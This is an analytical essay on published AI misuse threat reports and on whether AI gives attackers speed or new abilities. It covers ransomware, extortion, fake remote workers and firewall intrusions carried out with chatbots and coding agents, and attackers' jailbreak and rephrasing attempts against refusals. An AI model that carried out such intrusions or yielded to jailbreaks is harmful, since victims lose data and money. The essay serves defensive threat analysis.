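# Does AI speed up malicious actors or give them new abilities? The evidence from observed misuse

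## What is the difference between a productivity gain and a new ability?

Criminals, spies and propagandists use commercial AI models, and since 2024 the companies that run those models have published threat reports. A threat report describes malicious activity that an AI company or a security firm found and stopped. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, began in February 2024 and had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks by October 2025, according to *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (Nimmo, Bumanglag and colleagues, 2025). Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published reports in March, August and November 2025, and *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* in September 2026. Google's Threat Intelligence Group writes a similar series, and Google also owns Mandiant, a firm that organisations call in after a break-in.

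These companies agree that attackers use AI a great deal, but they disagree with one another, and sometimes with their own earlier reports, about what attackers gain from it. With a productivity gain, attackers do the same things as before, but faster, more cheaply or more often. With a new ability, they do something they couldn't do before. The difference matters to network defenders because faster attackers create more work of a familiar kind, while people who become able to attack add to the number of attackers.

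### What the reporting companies can see

A provider, the company that runs an AI model, can see its customers' prompts and the model's replies. If a customer is running an agent (a model that runs commands and uses tools over many steps), the provider can often see the commands too. In *Influence and cyber operations* (2024), OpenAI's investigators placed most of the activity they saw in an "intermediate phase", after the actors had acquired internet access, email addresses and social media accounts but before they had sent out the finished malware or posts.

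Investigators often have to guess what happens after someone misuses a model. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a romance scam, probably run from Cambodia, whose operators seemed to be talking to hundreds of targets at a time and taking in thousands of dollars a day. Those figures came from what the scammers typed into ChatGPT, and OpenAI could not check them. Anthropic similarly cannot see influence operations once they go live, so its investigators turn to public reporting and data from other platforms.

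A provider also sees little of the actor's other tools. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes an influence operation, probably Russian, that used ChatGPT to write video prompts apparently meant for other companies' models. Occasionally a provider learns by accident what an actor did with other tools. A ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked the model to plan a covert campaign against the Japanese prime minister, and it refused. The same user later had ChatGPT edit status reports, from which OpenAI inferred that the campaign had gone ahead without its model.

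It is even harder to determine how skilled the actor was before using AI. Anthropic learned that two operators in one Chinese-speaking espionage group were undergraduates on a computing course, and that one of them had interned at a security company. Few cases include that much background, and even these details don't show what the two students could have done without Claude.

Incident responders investigate attacks from the victim's side, so they can see effects that an AI provider misses, but they often have to infer the AI's part from traces. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* reports that Mandiant's investigators traced a campaign that compromised thousands of credentials in under six hours to a set of AI agents, which the attacker had assembled after breaking into an organisation's cloud systems. For the May 2026 edition of the *GTIG AI Threat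 Tracker*, Google's analysts examined an exploit for a zero-day (a flaw the software's maker does not know about when an attacker first exploits it). They concluded with high confidence that a criminal group had built it with an AI model, probably not Google's own, because the code had textbook formatting, teaching-style comments and an invented severity score. These traces are decent evidence that AI was involved, but much weaker evidence about whether the group could have found the flaw without it.

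Anthropic's cases are also selected. It describes them as the most notable and novel it has found and warns that they are not typical misuse. They can establish that something happened, but they can't be used to estimate an average.

### The stages of an operation

Investigators usually break a cyber operation into stages. The attacker first finds targets by scanning the internet for vulnerable machines or collecting exposed passwords and access keys. They then get in with a stolen password, through an unpatched flaw, or by tricking an employee. Once inside, they move through the network, gaining wider permissions and looking for systems that hold valuable data. They copy the data out. Finally, they make money from it by selling it, demanding payment to keep it private, or using it to reach the next victim. A spy service can skip the last stage because it wants the data itself.

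Anthropic's account of suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing data and threatening to publish it, covers the whole sequence from finding a way in to extortion. Anthropic tracks these affiliates as GTG-50014. One operator downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for access keys that developers had left inside. Another affiliate broke into a software company and from there extracted data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers. At a technology provider, the operators stole more than a terabyte of data and posted it on a public website to press for a ransom.

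*Hacking with AI* (2024), from the Washington think tank the Atlantic Council, splits the question of whether AI helps hackers by attack phase and type of actor. A hypothetical example shows why this is sensible. Suppose a competent thief needs 100 hours for a job: 30 to find targets, 10 to get in, 20 to move through the network, 30 to extract and sort the data, and 10 to extort the victim. If AI makes everything except the extortion ten times faster, the job takes 19 hours. The thief can now do about five jobs in the time one used to take, and extortion takes up more than half of each job. A second person knows how to find targets and extort victims but not how to get in, so they can't finish the job without help. AI help with getting in is a productivity gain for the thief and a new ability for the second person.

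### Uplift

The usual word for AI's contribution is uplift: the difference between what an actor achieves with AI and what the same actor would have achieved without it. For an actor $a$, a task $t$ and a time budget $b$,

$$U(a,t,b) = Y_{\text{AI}}(a,t,b) - Y_{\text{no AI}}(a,t,b)$$

where $Y$ is the outcome one has decided to count, such as the chance of finishing the task, the number of victims or the money taken. A threat report carries evidence about the first term only. The second describes something that never took place, and researchers have to estimate it by indirect means.

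An actor's counterfactual ability is what they could have done without AI, using their own skill, search engines, ordinary tools and hired help, which can be a lot. In 2024, CyberAv3ngers, a group with suspected ties to Iran's Revolutionary Guard, used ChatGPT. OpenAI noted that much of what the group asked was the sort of thing an attacker would once have looked up in a search engine. On those questions, the group's ability with AI must have been close to its ability without it.

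The time budget matters because a slow attacker looks the same as an incapable one over a short enough period. Someone who needs a month for each break-in can't complete one in a week. A tool that cuts the time to a few days therefore looks like a new ability if the budget is a week, and like a productivity gain if it is a year.

The choice of $Y$ can also reverse the answer. A French advertising agency used Claude to run about 70 fake news sites, which published at least 8,913 articles in some 20 languages. If the outcome is articles published, the uplift was probably enormous. But Anthropic found little sign that real people engaged with most of them, so the uplift in people reached was close to nothing, at least by the time Anthropic shut the account down. Anthropic's definition of uplift covers both a boost in capability and the extra harm done with AI compared with without it, and an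 actor can get a large boost while causing very little extra harm.

### New to the actor, new to the world

The word "novel" causes much of the confusion because it can mean new to the person or new as a technique. In an invented case, Marta, a concert ticket reseller who has never written a program, wants the customer records of a chain of gyms. The chain's web server has a flaw that the manufacturer released a fix for eight months ago, and professional thieves have already used the flaw against hundreds of firms. Marta gives an AI agent the chain's name and a goal. By evening she has 40,000 records and has demanded money from the chain.

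An investigator writes, correctly, that nothing in the attack was novel, since the flaw, the method of entry and the extortion were all old. AI still gave Marta a new ability, because a day earlier she could have done none of it. The ability was new to the actor, meaning that she had lacked it though others had it. An ability is new to the world only if no known attacker had it before, so hers did not qualify.

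Marta's case is harder to classify if she knew a forum where someone would have done the job for $300. Hiring help counts as something she could have done without AI, so AI would have saved her some money and the risk of dealing with a stranger, which looks more like a productivity gain than a new ability. A provider can't tell from its logs whether such a person existed and would have worked for her.

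In a September 2026 report, Anthropic's investigators wrote that no operation they described depended on an "entirely novel technique", and listed familiar methods such as using stolen credentials, exploiting unpatched devices and phishing. They also wrote that people outside governments now have capabilities that only states had before. The two statements are consistent, because a technique that already exists can be new to the people using it. But a journalist who quotes only one of them will give readers a very different idea of what Anthropic found.

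### Compared with what?

AI policy borrowed the word "marginal" from economics to describe the extra harm from one more tool. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) defines marginal risk as the additional risk that a technology brings relative to closed AI models or to what existed already, such as web search. The paper is about open models, whose weights anyone can download, but its reasoning applies to AI misuse more broadly. It asks analysts to name the threat and the likely attackers, describe existing risks and defences, give evidence of what the model adds, consider how easily defenders could adapt, and state their assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven misuse studies against this list and found six incomplete.

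In one of their worked examples, Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk from automated searching for software flaws to be low, since attackers had long had free tools for the purpose and there was no evidence at the time that any had succeeded in using open models for it. In another, they judged the marginal risk from sexual images made without the subject's consent to be considerable. People had been able to make such images in Photoshop for years, but AI models could learn a particular person's likeness and were easy for non-experts to use. This second judgment rests largely on an ability that already existed but was new to a great many people. An existing tool therefore doesn't reduce marginal risk to zero unless the people in question could have used it.

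Marginal risk concerns society, so it includes how well defenders respond, while uplift concerns one actor. The baseline for marginal risk can also change. If last year's model already helps attackers a good deal, this year's slightly better one may add little marginal risk, even if its gain over having no AI is large. Both are still rarely measured, because most evaluations do not systematically compare models with existing tools, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026).

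Anthropic made this comparison in September 2026 by looking at speed, scale and depth. Its examples of speed include an intruder who went from one stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. For scale, it described individual operators handling dozens of victims in parallel. Depth is the most loosely defined of the three and seems to mean how far an actor gets into a system or a technical subject. A plausible example is the Russian espionage group that spent several days taking apart a stolen drone vision system and obtained its parts list, its suppliers and details of an unannounced product. All of these are measurements of actors using AI. For the comparison without AI, Anthropic relied on its informed judgment that such campaigns would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier, which is not a measurement of what these particular people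 could do on their own.

### Two readings of the evidence

Two readings recur, but companies do not divide neatly between them. In the November 2025 edition of its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, Google wrote that attackers were no longer using AI "just for productivity gains", citing malware that changes its behaviour while it runs. Three months later, in the February 2026 edition, it again described productivity gains in reconnaissance, deceiving people and writing malware.

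On the productivity reading, attackers "bolt AI onto old playbooks to move faster", in the words of Nimmo and colleagues, and do not get novel offensive capability from the models. Mandiant found that in 2025 the gains came mostly in the early phases of an attack. Even in May 2026, the most common use Google saw was research and troubleshooting, which is also how ordinary customers use AI. In November 2026, Kidwai reported in *Google Issues Ominous Warning* that intruders still get in through exposed credentials and unpatched flaws. People who hold this view conclude that the defences that worked before are still the right ones, but that defenders need to apply them faster.

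People who hold the new-ability reading would answer that most techniques have been public for years, but most people couldn't use them because they lacked the skilled labour to find targets, build tools, work through each network and sort the stolen data. AI, they argue, now supplies that labour to anyone who can state a goal. Townsend (2026) makes this claim in the headline *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns*. According to Anthropic, a lone hacktivist got inside at least 14 organisations in the spring of 2026. On this view, AI gave him a new ability rather than just making him faster, because he did the work of a team he didn't have.

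## What did the 2024 reports mean by "incremental"?

The productivity reading goes back to a few reports from 2024 and January 2025, in which Microsoft, OpenAI and Google described what state-backed hackers and propagandists had typed into chatbots. OpenAI said the hackers gained "limited, incremental capabilities", meaning that the model gave them little they couldn't have got from public tools without AI. The phrase was not an estimate of how much work AI saved the attackers, because nobody had timed them.

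### Five state-linked groups

In February 2024, Microsoft and OpenAI announced that they had shut five state-linked groups out of OpenAI's services. Microsoft's analysts were already tracking more than 300 groups, 160 of them state actors, and knew some of the infrastructure they used. They passed this information to OpenAI, which looked for the same groups among its customers.

Microsoft's *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (2024) lists what each group used AI for. Forest Blizzard, which Microsoft links to Russian military intelligence, researched satellite communications and radar and asked for help with basic scripts. Emerald Sleet, from North Korea, looked for experts on North Korean defence and drafted text that was probably for phishing emails, which trick people into opening a malicious file or giving up a password. Crimson Sandstorm, from Iran, wrote a phishing email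 meant to draw prominent feminists to a website the group had built. Charcoal Typhoon, from China, asked for scripts, translations and explanations of common hacking tools. Salmon Typhoon, also Chinese, mostly used the model as a search engine, and the model declined its request for code that looked malicious.

Microsoft reported no "particularly novel or unique" techniques and no significant attacks that used the models it monitored. It called AI "another productivity tool" for attackers. It applied the word "incremental" to the attackers' behaviour, explaining that it was publishing to expose the "early-stage, incremental moves" of well-known groups.

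OpenAI used "incremental" to describe the capabilities of its models. According to *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024), GPT-4 offered "only limited, incremental capabilities for malicious cybersecurity tasks" beyond what people could already achieve with public tools that don't use AI. OpenAI based that judgment on earlier tests in which it and outside security experts tried to misuse GPT-4, and it described the five groups' activity only as "consistent" with those tests. The activity is weak support for the judgment because the groups mainly looked up public information, translated, fixed errors and wrote simple code, and these tasks were too easy to show whether GPT-4 could have helped with something hard.

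### Influence operations

In May 2024, OpenAI reported on five covert influence operations: two from Russia, one from China, one from Iran, and one from a commercial company in Israel. It rated them on the Brookings Institution's six-point Breakout Scale, which measures how far a covert campaign spreads. None scored above 2, which means the operators posted on several platforms but their campaigns did not spread into authentic communities.

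But OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024) also reports that the operators produced more text, with fewer language errors, "than would have been possible for the human operators alone". This is quite a strong claim of uplift, although OpenAI gave no figures for it. As with the French agency's fake news sites, the operators increased their output but not their readership.

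### The three cyber cases of October 2024

OpenAI's October 2024 report has three hacking cases, and all three began with a tip from outside the company.

SweetSpecter, a suspected Chinese group, sent phishing emails to OpenAI employees while posing as a ChatGPT user with a technical problem. OpenAI's security systems blocked the emails sent to work addresses. By tracing the campaign's infrastructure, its investigators found ChatGPT accounts whose users had asked about known software flaws and which themes would interest government employees. The users had also sought help debugging code for sending bulk text messages and finding weaknesses in a large car manufacturer's systems. OpenAI concluded that the model did not appear to give the group "novel capabilities or directions" that the group couldn't have found in several public resources.

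CyberAv3ngers, an Iranian group, used ChatGPT much like a search engine. The group asked for the default passwords of industrial equipment, for lists of electricity companies in Jordan, and for help repairing and disguising scripts. OpenAI judged that ChatGPT had given it only "limited, incremental capabilities that are already achievable" with public, non-AI tools.

This is the best supported of the three verdicts because CyberAv3ngers' past attacks show what it could do with ordinary tools. It had recently attacked a water authority in Pennsylvania and disrupted water supplies in County Mayo, Ireland, for two days. Its campaigns often relied on weak or default passwords, well-documented flaws and open-source scanning tools.

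STORM-0817, also Iranian, was still building its software when OpenAI found the group. It used ChatGPT to debug fairly crude Android spyware and the server behind it, and to write a tool for collecting Instagram profiles, which it tested on a journalist critical of the Iranian government. It also used ChatGPT to translate the LinkedIn profiles of Pakistani cybersecurity professionals into Persian. OpenAI again found that the model gave only limited, incremental capabilities "beyond what is already achievable" with public tools.

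Taken literally, the verdicts on the two Iranian groups differ, because capabilities that public tools already provide are no gain, while capabilities beyond those tools are a small one. OpenAI probably didn't intend the distinction, since it introduced the STORM-0817 judgment as similar to the SweetSpecter one. But "incremental" evidently covered anything from no gain to a small gain, and OpenAI did not explain how it told them apart.

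Across the whole report, OpenAI had seen no "meaningful breakthroughs" in attackers' ability to create substantially new malware or build viral audiences. It said this matched its assessment of GPT-4o, then its main model. Under its Preparedness Framework, which sets its capability thresholds, OpenAI had not found that GPT-4o materially advanced the exploitation of real-world software flaws. The observed misuse gives that assessment only limited support, because the three groups spent most of their prompts on lookups, scripts and debugging and hardly tested the model's ability to exploit flaws. Investigators would have seen much the same activity if GPT-4o had been better at exploiting flaws but the groups hadn't tried to use it that way.

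In the October report, the deception that reached the most people was a hoax about AI. On 18 June 2024, an account on X posted what looked like an error message from a Russian troll whose GPT-4o credits had run out. The post got five reposts and three likes, but posts about it spread at least a thousand times further, and journalists began to ask about it. Someone had apparently written the message by hand and got the code format and the model's name wrong. OpenAI traced the activity to a user probably in the United States. The same user had earlier used ChatGPT to pick arguments with strangers about fantasy games, motorcycles and whether the Earth is flat, but none of those arguments attracted comparable attention.

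The word "limited" fits another case in the report less well. An operation that OpenAI called A2Z ran about 150 accounts on X and Facebook, many of which praised the government of Azerbaijan. OpenAI estimated that this would probably have taken a large team of people before AI. After OpenAI cut off the operators in early June, the accounts it had identified stopped posting until at least late August, when some resumed. This suggests that the operators depended on the model, though they may also have stopped because they had been discovered. Their audience was always small, so OpenAI could describe the operation's impact as limited even though AI seems to have replaced most of the staff.

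### What a comparison with public tools can show

Investigators reach all these verdicts by checking whether what the model gave the attacker was publicly available without AI. If it was, they call the model's contribution limited.

Checking whether the same information and tools were already public is a good way to find out whether an ability is new to the world. If a flaw has an entry in a public database and a scanning tool is free to download, a chatbot that explains them hasn't created a new form of attack. The 2024 reports are fairly convincing on this, because Microsoft, OpenAI and Google all looked for new techniques and found none.

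However, uplift depends on who the actor is and how much time they have, and the comparison leaves out both. Almost anyone could find the default password for an industrial router in a few minutes, because it is usually in a manual. Programming guides and forums are also public, but how much they help someone debug code depends on that person's programming skill.

Suppose a STORM-0817 programmer would have needed two weeks to get the server working with public documentation, and ChatGPT cut this to two days. OpenAI would be right that the model provided nothing unavailable elsewhere, but the programmer would still have saved 12 days. Now suppose the programmer would have given up after a week without ChatGPT. The model would then have given the actor a new ability, because the server would not otherwise have worked. Both cases fit the prompts OpenAI described and its verdict.

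The providers' safeguards also accounted for some of the limits. A model's refusal to write malware limits what attackers get from it but doesn't show what the model could have written. An attacker who moves to a model that refuses less might gain more. The companies' verdicts therefore apply only to their own products with the safeguards on.

### Google's split between skilled and less skilled attackers

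Google's *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (January 2025) came closer to addressing who benefits. It examined how government-backed groups that Google already tracked had used the Gemini web app, and found users among hacking groups from more than 20 countries. The heaviest users were Iranian, with more than ten groups, while Russian groups used it little. The hackers mainly wanted help with code, explanations of publicly reported flaws, background on their targets, and advice on what to do once inside a network. Google compared the Chinese groups to IT administrators trying to streamline their work.

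When Gemini refused a request, the attackers tried basic workarounds. They rephrased the request, sent it again, or pasted in a publicly available jailbreak, a prompt meant to make a model ignore its safety training. Google reported that these attempts failed. It concluded that attackers were finding productivity gains "but not yet developing novel capabilities", and that current models on their own were unlikely to give them breakthroughs.

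Google compared skilled attackers' use of generative AI to the use of Metasploit and Cobalt Strike. Security testers use these toolkits to imitate attacks, and criminals use them too because they package known methods conveniently. For less skilled attackers, Google called AI "a learning and productivity tool" that let them develop tools and take up existing techniques more quickly.

Google presented both as gains in speed, but some less skilled actors may have gained new abilities if they would not otherwise have learned the techniques. Google's study was poorly suited to testing this because it covered government-backed groups, and most amateurs don't belong to one.

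### The verdict after 2024

OpenAI kept the same verdict on hacking through 2025, with some changes in wording. In February 2025 it described accounts that probably belonged to North Korean hackers. It had again found them through a tip, this time from an industry partner. The users had asked for help with tools for breaking into computers remotely and with phishing aimed at cryptocurrency investors. According to OpenAI, the model either refused or gave replies that offered no novel capability.

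The comparison with public tools hardly applies to one case in the same report. People posing as job applicants, in a pattern that matched North Korean schemes to earn foreign income, used ChatGPT to write their CVs, invent referees and answer interview questions. Once they appeared to have the jobs, they used it to write code, solve technical problems and message colleagues. A search engine can find a sample CV, but it can't do this work for them. OpenAI did not try to assess the uplift by judging whether these people could have kept the jobs on their own, because it saw only a small part of the scheme. By June 2025, as Nimmo and colleagues reported, similar groups were automating CV writing and apparently hiring contractors in Africa to pose as applicants. OpenAI's investigators still could not assess how often the schemes succeeded.

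In October 2025, OpenAI's investigators reported on three hacking cases and found no new tactics or novel offensive capability. Nimmo and colleagues described a Russian-speaking malware developer in almost the same sentence OpenAI had used about SweetSpecter a year earlier. But they wrote that a Chinese-speaking group, which produced phishing emails and tools, sought "incremental efficiency in existing workflows". OpenAI had applied "incremental" to capability in 2024. Applying it to efficiency is a more accurate description of what investigators were seeing, and makes clear that the gain was in time and effort. The investigators listed the probable benefits as fewer language mistakes, faster routine code and quicker fixes when something broke.

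That report also contains some evidence about what the attackers could have done without AI. Many of the Russian speaker's requests required deep knowledge of Windows, so this person was not a beginner. The Chinese-speaking operators discussed encryption in detail but then protected their traffic with a single fixed key, which led Nimmo and colleagues to call them technically competent but unsophisticated. A provider can learn a good deal about attackers' skill from their prompts, but still has to guess how long the work would have taken without the model.

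OpenAI's February 2026 report covers scams, influence operations and a probable Chinese attempt to cultivate contacts among American officials and analysts, but no malware or intrusion cases. In the summary, OpenAI did not repeat or withdraw its verdict on hacking. It wrote that attackers combine AI with traditional tools such as websites and social media accounts, and that AI-generated content did not seem to determine by itself how many people a campaign reached. Google had already announced in November 2025 that attackers had moved beyond productivity gains.

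### How much weight the verdict can bear

OpenAI's reports from February 2024 to October 2025 contain little more than a dozen hacking cases in total, and OpenAI called the ones it published in October 2024 a sample. Microsoft also described its five groups as a sample, chosen because they best represented the techniques that defenders needed to track.

How investigators found the groups matters more than how many they found. Microsoft started from infrastructure it already knew, Google from groups it already tracked, and OpenAI in several cases from a tip. Groups found in these ways have usually been hacking for some time without much help from AI, so a chatbot is least likely to give them a new ability. No one would have been tracking a beginner with no history. This selection weakens the finding about new techniques less, because state-backed groups have the money, staff and time to experiment.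 They were a reasonable place to look for anyone using a chatbot to invent a new kind of attack in 2024.

The attackers in these reports mostly used chatbots, so the reports' conclusions don't transfer to agents. With a chatbot, a person had to write each request, copy out the answer, run it and come back with the error message. In the Russian-speaking developer's case, Nimmo and colleagues noted that nobody had used OpenAI's models to run the attack tools. Google also distinguished between using a model to speed up a campaign and instructing a model or agent to carry out a malicious action itself, and put the overwhelming majority of what it saw in the first category.

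The largest gap is that the reports don't measure how much time AI saved attackers. OpenAI reported time savings in 2024 only for its own investigators, who used ChatGPT to sort, translate and summarise the attackers' conversations. It said its AI tools had cut the May investigations from weeks or months to days, and in October it said they had cut some steps of analysis from days to minutes. Attackers who were translating profiles and researching targets had similar work to do, but OpenAI published no such figure for them.

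## Have people with little skill done things they could not have done alone?

The 2024 reports covered groups that investigators were already tracking, so beginners rarely appeared in them. In 2025 Anthropic began to publish cases of people who it judged could not have done the work without AI. Five of Anthropic's cases and one from Amazon include enough detail to examine the evidence that the person lacked the skill, and what the person still failed to do with AI.

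AI can make up for missing ability in three ways. It can replace a skill, giving the actor working code they couldn't write or repair. It can replace a team, letting one competent person do the work of several. It can also teach the actor a skill, which they then keep. These differ in what happens if the provider closes the account. An actor who relied on AI for a skill has to stop, while one who relied on it for labour can continue much more slowly. The ban has little effect on an actor who learned from it.

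### People who depended on the model

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) contains the clearest case of AI replacing a skill. Someone in the United Kingdom, whom Anthropic tracks as GTG-5004, had Claude write ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can demand money to unlock them. This person began advertising it on criminal forums in January 2025. The ransomware alone cost $400, a kit with a web panel for managing victims cost $800, and a tool for hiding programs from antivirus software cost $1,200.

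Anthropic concluded that the seller could not write the encryption or the evasion code, or fix either one when it broke. Its investigators were well placed to judge because they could read the conversations. But someone can rely heavily on a model and still be able to work without it. Anthropic also describes a Russian-speaking malware developer who left most of the coding to Claude but knew the internals of Windows well. The two presumably asked different kinds of questions, but outsiders can't check. Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Thwarts Hacker Attempts to Misuse Claude AI for Cybercrime* (2025) pointed out that Anthropic had not published the prompts. The examples Anthropic did show of what users typed were simulations it had written itself.

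It is also unclear how much damage the seller did. Anthropic gave no number of sales and identified no victims. Someone has to break into a network before ransomware can do damage there, and Anthropic did not report that the seller tried.

North Korea was already placing people in foreign software jobs under false identities before language models existed. These workers used to train for years at places such as Kim Il Sung University, which probably limited how many the state could send. In 2025 Anthropic found workers who seemed unable to write basic code, fix errors or compose a professional email without Claude, yet were passing technical interviews and keeping their jobs. About 80% of their use of Claude was consistent with already having a job. Most of it, 61%, concerned the parts of websites and apps that users see, and only 3% concerned the servers behind them, though that may reflect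 which jobs they applied for.

The evidence of low skill is again Anthropic's reading of the conversations. Its simulated examples include a worker asking how to use Outlook and another asking what a smiling emoticon means, questions that competent remote programmers rarely need to ask. The evidence of success is weaker. Anthropic could see the work these people asked Claude to do but not what their managers thought of them, and it relied on public reporting for the claim that they held jobs at Fortune 500 companies.

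If Anthropic is right, AI gave the workers a new ability, because they could not have held these jobs without it. But North Korea already knew how to run the scheme, and AI allowed it to use people it had not trained. The state could therefore fill more jobs with the same amount of labour and training.

### Did anyone learn?

The best candidate for a case of AI teaching someone new skills is an amateur with limited coding ability, described in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025). This person started with a basic open-source toolkit, probably obtained ready-made. With Claude's help, they expanded it into a suite that could recognise faces and search the dark web, which people reach through anonymising software. They also turned a simple script generator into a program with a graphical interface that produced malware designed to avoid detection. Anthropic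 suggested that AI might "flatten the learning curve" for people like this.

However, Anthropic showed that the tools improved but did not show that the person became more skilled. Someone who keeps asking a model for a better program can get one without understanding it. To show that the person learned, an investigator would have to see them work without the model, or at least see their questions become more advanced, and Anthropic reported neither. It also could not confirm that anyone had used the malware on a victim.

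In January 2025, Google called AI a learning tool for less skilled attackers. By August, Anthropic was describing the ransomware seller's kind of competence as "outsourced rather than acquired". Some less skilled attackers have probably learned from AI, as many ordinary programmers have, but none of these six cases documents an actor who learned a skill from a model and kept it.

### One person and many victims

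In the extortion campaign that Anthropic tracks as GTG-2002, AI did the work of a team rather than making up for a lack of skill. One operator used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to scan for vulnerable systems, steal passwords, move through networks and sort stolen data. The targets included government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. The operator threatened to publish the stolen data rather than encrypting it, and usually demanded between $75,000 and $500,000. Claude analysed each victim's finances to suggest a sum, then wrote a ransom note that cited the victim's financial figures, its number of employees and the regulations it was likely to have broken.

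This operator clearly already knew how to break into networks. They gave Claude a file setting out their preferred methods and how to choose among targets, and Anthropic called them a "sophisticated cybercriminal". Anthropic wrote in its summary that such attacks would otherwise have needed a team, but in the full report it called them "more difficult and time-consuming" for one person to carry out by hand. The weaker description fits the evidence better, given the operator's skill.

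The size of the campaign is also uncertain. Anthropic wrote in one place that the operator had targeted at least 17 organisations, and in another that the operation had potentially affected that many within a month. Some of them lost data, but Anthropic did not report how many, or whether any paid.

A lone hacktivist (a hacker with political motives) went further, getting inside at least 14 organisations in the spring of 2026. Anthropic, which tracks this French speaker as GTG-50029, counted 42 targets, including political parties, media outlets, think tanks and the software companies that served them. Euronews' *L'IA d'Anthropic utilisée pour pirater plusieurs organisations d’extrême droite françaises* (2026) identified the victims as French far-right organisations. Loupia (2026), in *Un hacker français a utilisé Claude pour pirater des dizaines d’organisations*, reported that the hacker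 had got into an unnamed political party.

The hacktivist took an estimated 12 to 26 gigabytes of databases, including details of party members and donors, and a mailbox of 15,000 messages. They took about 140,000 more records from a campaign-management platform, including people's political opinions. The hacktivist then built a search engine that combined the stolen material with tens of millions of rows from other data breaches, including national health identifiers, and put it on the dark web, where visitors could search by name for people linked to the movement. A lone activist would normally need other people to break in, write the software and clean the data.

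Anthropic presents the case as an example of AI turning low-level hacktivists into the equivalent of well-resourced hacking groups, but it never says what this person could do beforehand. The hacktivist wrote a scanner that found other people's exposed API keys, the codes that let software use a paid service, and ran the month-long campaign on stolen access to AI. They also used Claude to develop and debug an exploit for a previously undocumented flaw, which worked on at least four websites. An experienced programmer could have done this faster with Claude, and a beginner might have managed it with a good enough agent. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* (2026) repeats Anthropic's claim about state-level capabilities in its headline, but this case supports the claim only if the hacktivist began with little skill.

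The attacker may also have been more than one person. In *Comment un hacker a constitué un gigantesque fichier de sympathisants d’extrême droite*, Paquette (2026) apparently described the same case and referred to one hacker or one team. He also reported that the attacker used at least one Chinese AI model alongside Claude. Anthropic did not say whether the hacktivist failed at the other 28 targets or never seriously tried to enter them.

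### What happened at well-defended targets

AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) reports that a Russian-speaking individual or small group, apparently after money, got into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries between 11 January and 18 February 2026. A firewall controls the traffic between an organisation's network and the internet, so its settings can contain passwords and a map of the network behind it. The attacker got in through weak passwords on devices that organisations had left open to the internet, not by exploiting a flaw in the firewalls. Amazon's investigators had evidence that AI providers usually lack, because the attacker had left attack plans, victims' data and source code on a publicly accessible server.

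Amazon rated the attacker's own ability as low to medium. The attacker could run standard hacking tools and automate routine tasks, but couldn't adapt an exploit, work out why one had failed or improvise when the usual approach didn't work. At least two commercial models made up for some of this by writing plans, commands and a large set of programs. The programs worked in simple conditions but broke in unusual ones. With this help, the attacker copied the complete database of user credentials at several organisations. The attacker then targeted backup servers, a common step before a ransomware attack, though Amazon did not report that one followed.

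The attacker mostly failed at better-defended targets. According to their notes, some victims had installed the fix for a flaw, some had closed the connection that the attack needed, and others ran versions of the software that the flaw didn't affect. In one network they had already broken into, they concluded that the most important systems were "well-protected" and that they had no way to exploit them. They then looked for easier targets instead of trying something new. Assured (2026) found that the attacker's logs covered more than 2,500 potential targets in over 100 countries. That figure may refer to a different stage of the operation from Amazon's 600, but it suggests that the attacker had enough targets to keep going despite frequent failures.

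In one instance the attacker gave a model the entire layout of a victim's network, including working passwords, and asked for a plan to reach the systems they couldn't get into. AWS found that the models' commands were technically accurate. But AI replaced skill only until conditions differed from the plan, because the attacker didn't know enough to notice what had changed or to ask a better question.

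This limit may not last. A better agent can diagnose its own failures, and the French hacktivist was debugging an exploit with Claude only a few months later. Amazon's findings describe what this attacker could do with the commercial models of early 2026, and unskilled people with later models may get further into well-defended networks.

### Could they have bought it?

Sceptics object that criminals have never needed these skills themselves. They could buy a kit, pay a freelancer or use ransomware as a service, in which developers rent their software to other criminals who carry out the attacks. Anyone who could have paid for the work gained less from AI than a reader of their conversations with the model would think.

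The UK seller's price list supports this objection. A customer with $400 could get ransomware without writing any code or using an AI model, and could presumably have bought something similar from another seller. Most of the security researchers Expert Insights had spoken to thought AI had so far mattered mainly for phishing, not for sophisticated malware, according to *Anthropic*, its write-up of the August 2025 cases. Anthropic accepts that the techniques were not new, and noted that anyone can download a ready-made attack framework such as PentAGI. However, PentAGI is a framework for AI agents, so it doesn't show what an attacker could have done without AI.

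One reply is that AI is much cheaper than people. If a freelancer charged $1,000 (an invented figure) to break into one organisation, the French hacktivist's 42 targets would have cost $42,000, with no ransom to cover it. The hacktivist instead ran the campaign on stolen AI access. For criminals who want to make money, a small firm that might pay $800 isn't worth attacking at $1,000 but is worth attacking with an agent that costs $50. Anthropic argues more generally that AI lowers the cost of an attack and leaves the payoff about the same, so attackers can profit from targets they would once have ignored. I expect this effect to be large, but neither Anthropic nor Amazon compared the cost of AI with what criminals charge for equivalent work.

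Someone who hires a hacker also risks that the hacker will take the money and disappear, or turn out to be working for the police. Criminals who buy AI access from resellers can be cheated too. Anthropic found a group, GTG-50021, that sold cheap access to Claude but secretly sent its customers' requests to a different model and stole their login details. Commercial AI carries its own risk for criminals, because the provider can read their conversations. Anthropic banned the accounts in the cases it described.

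Immediate help is harder to buy than software. A North Korean worker needs answers during a live coding test and throughout the working day, which is awkward to arrange with a freelancer. The French hacktivist built one of their tools as soon as they had found the weakness that let them install it. Still, people can be hired for some of this work, and in similar schemes contractors apparently posed as applicants.

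Finally, AI fits the work to the victim, whereas everyone who buys a kit gets the same one. The extortionist's ransom notes contained details of each victim's finances, and the French search engine depended on joining one movement's stolen records to older leaks. A hired specialist could have done both, but would have had to read through every victim's data, and that labour makes such work expensive.

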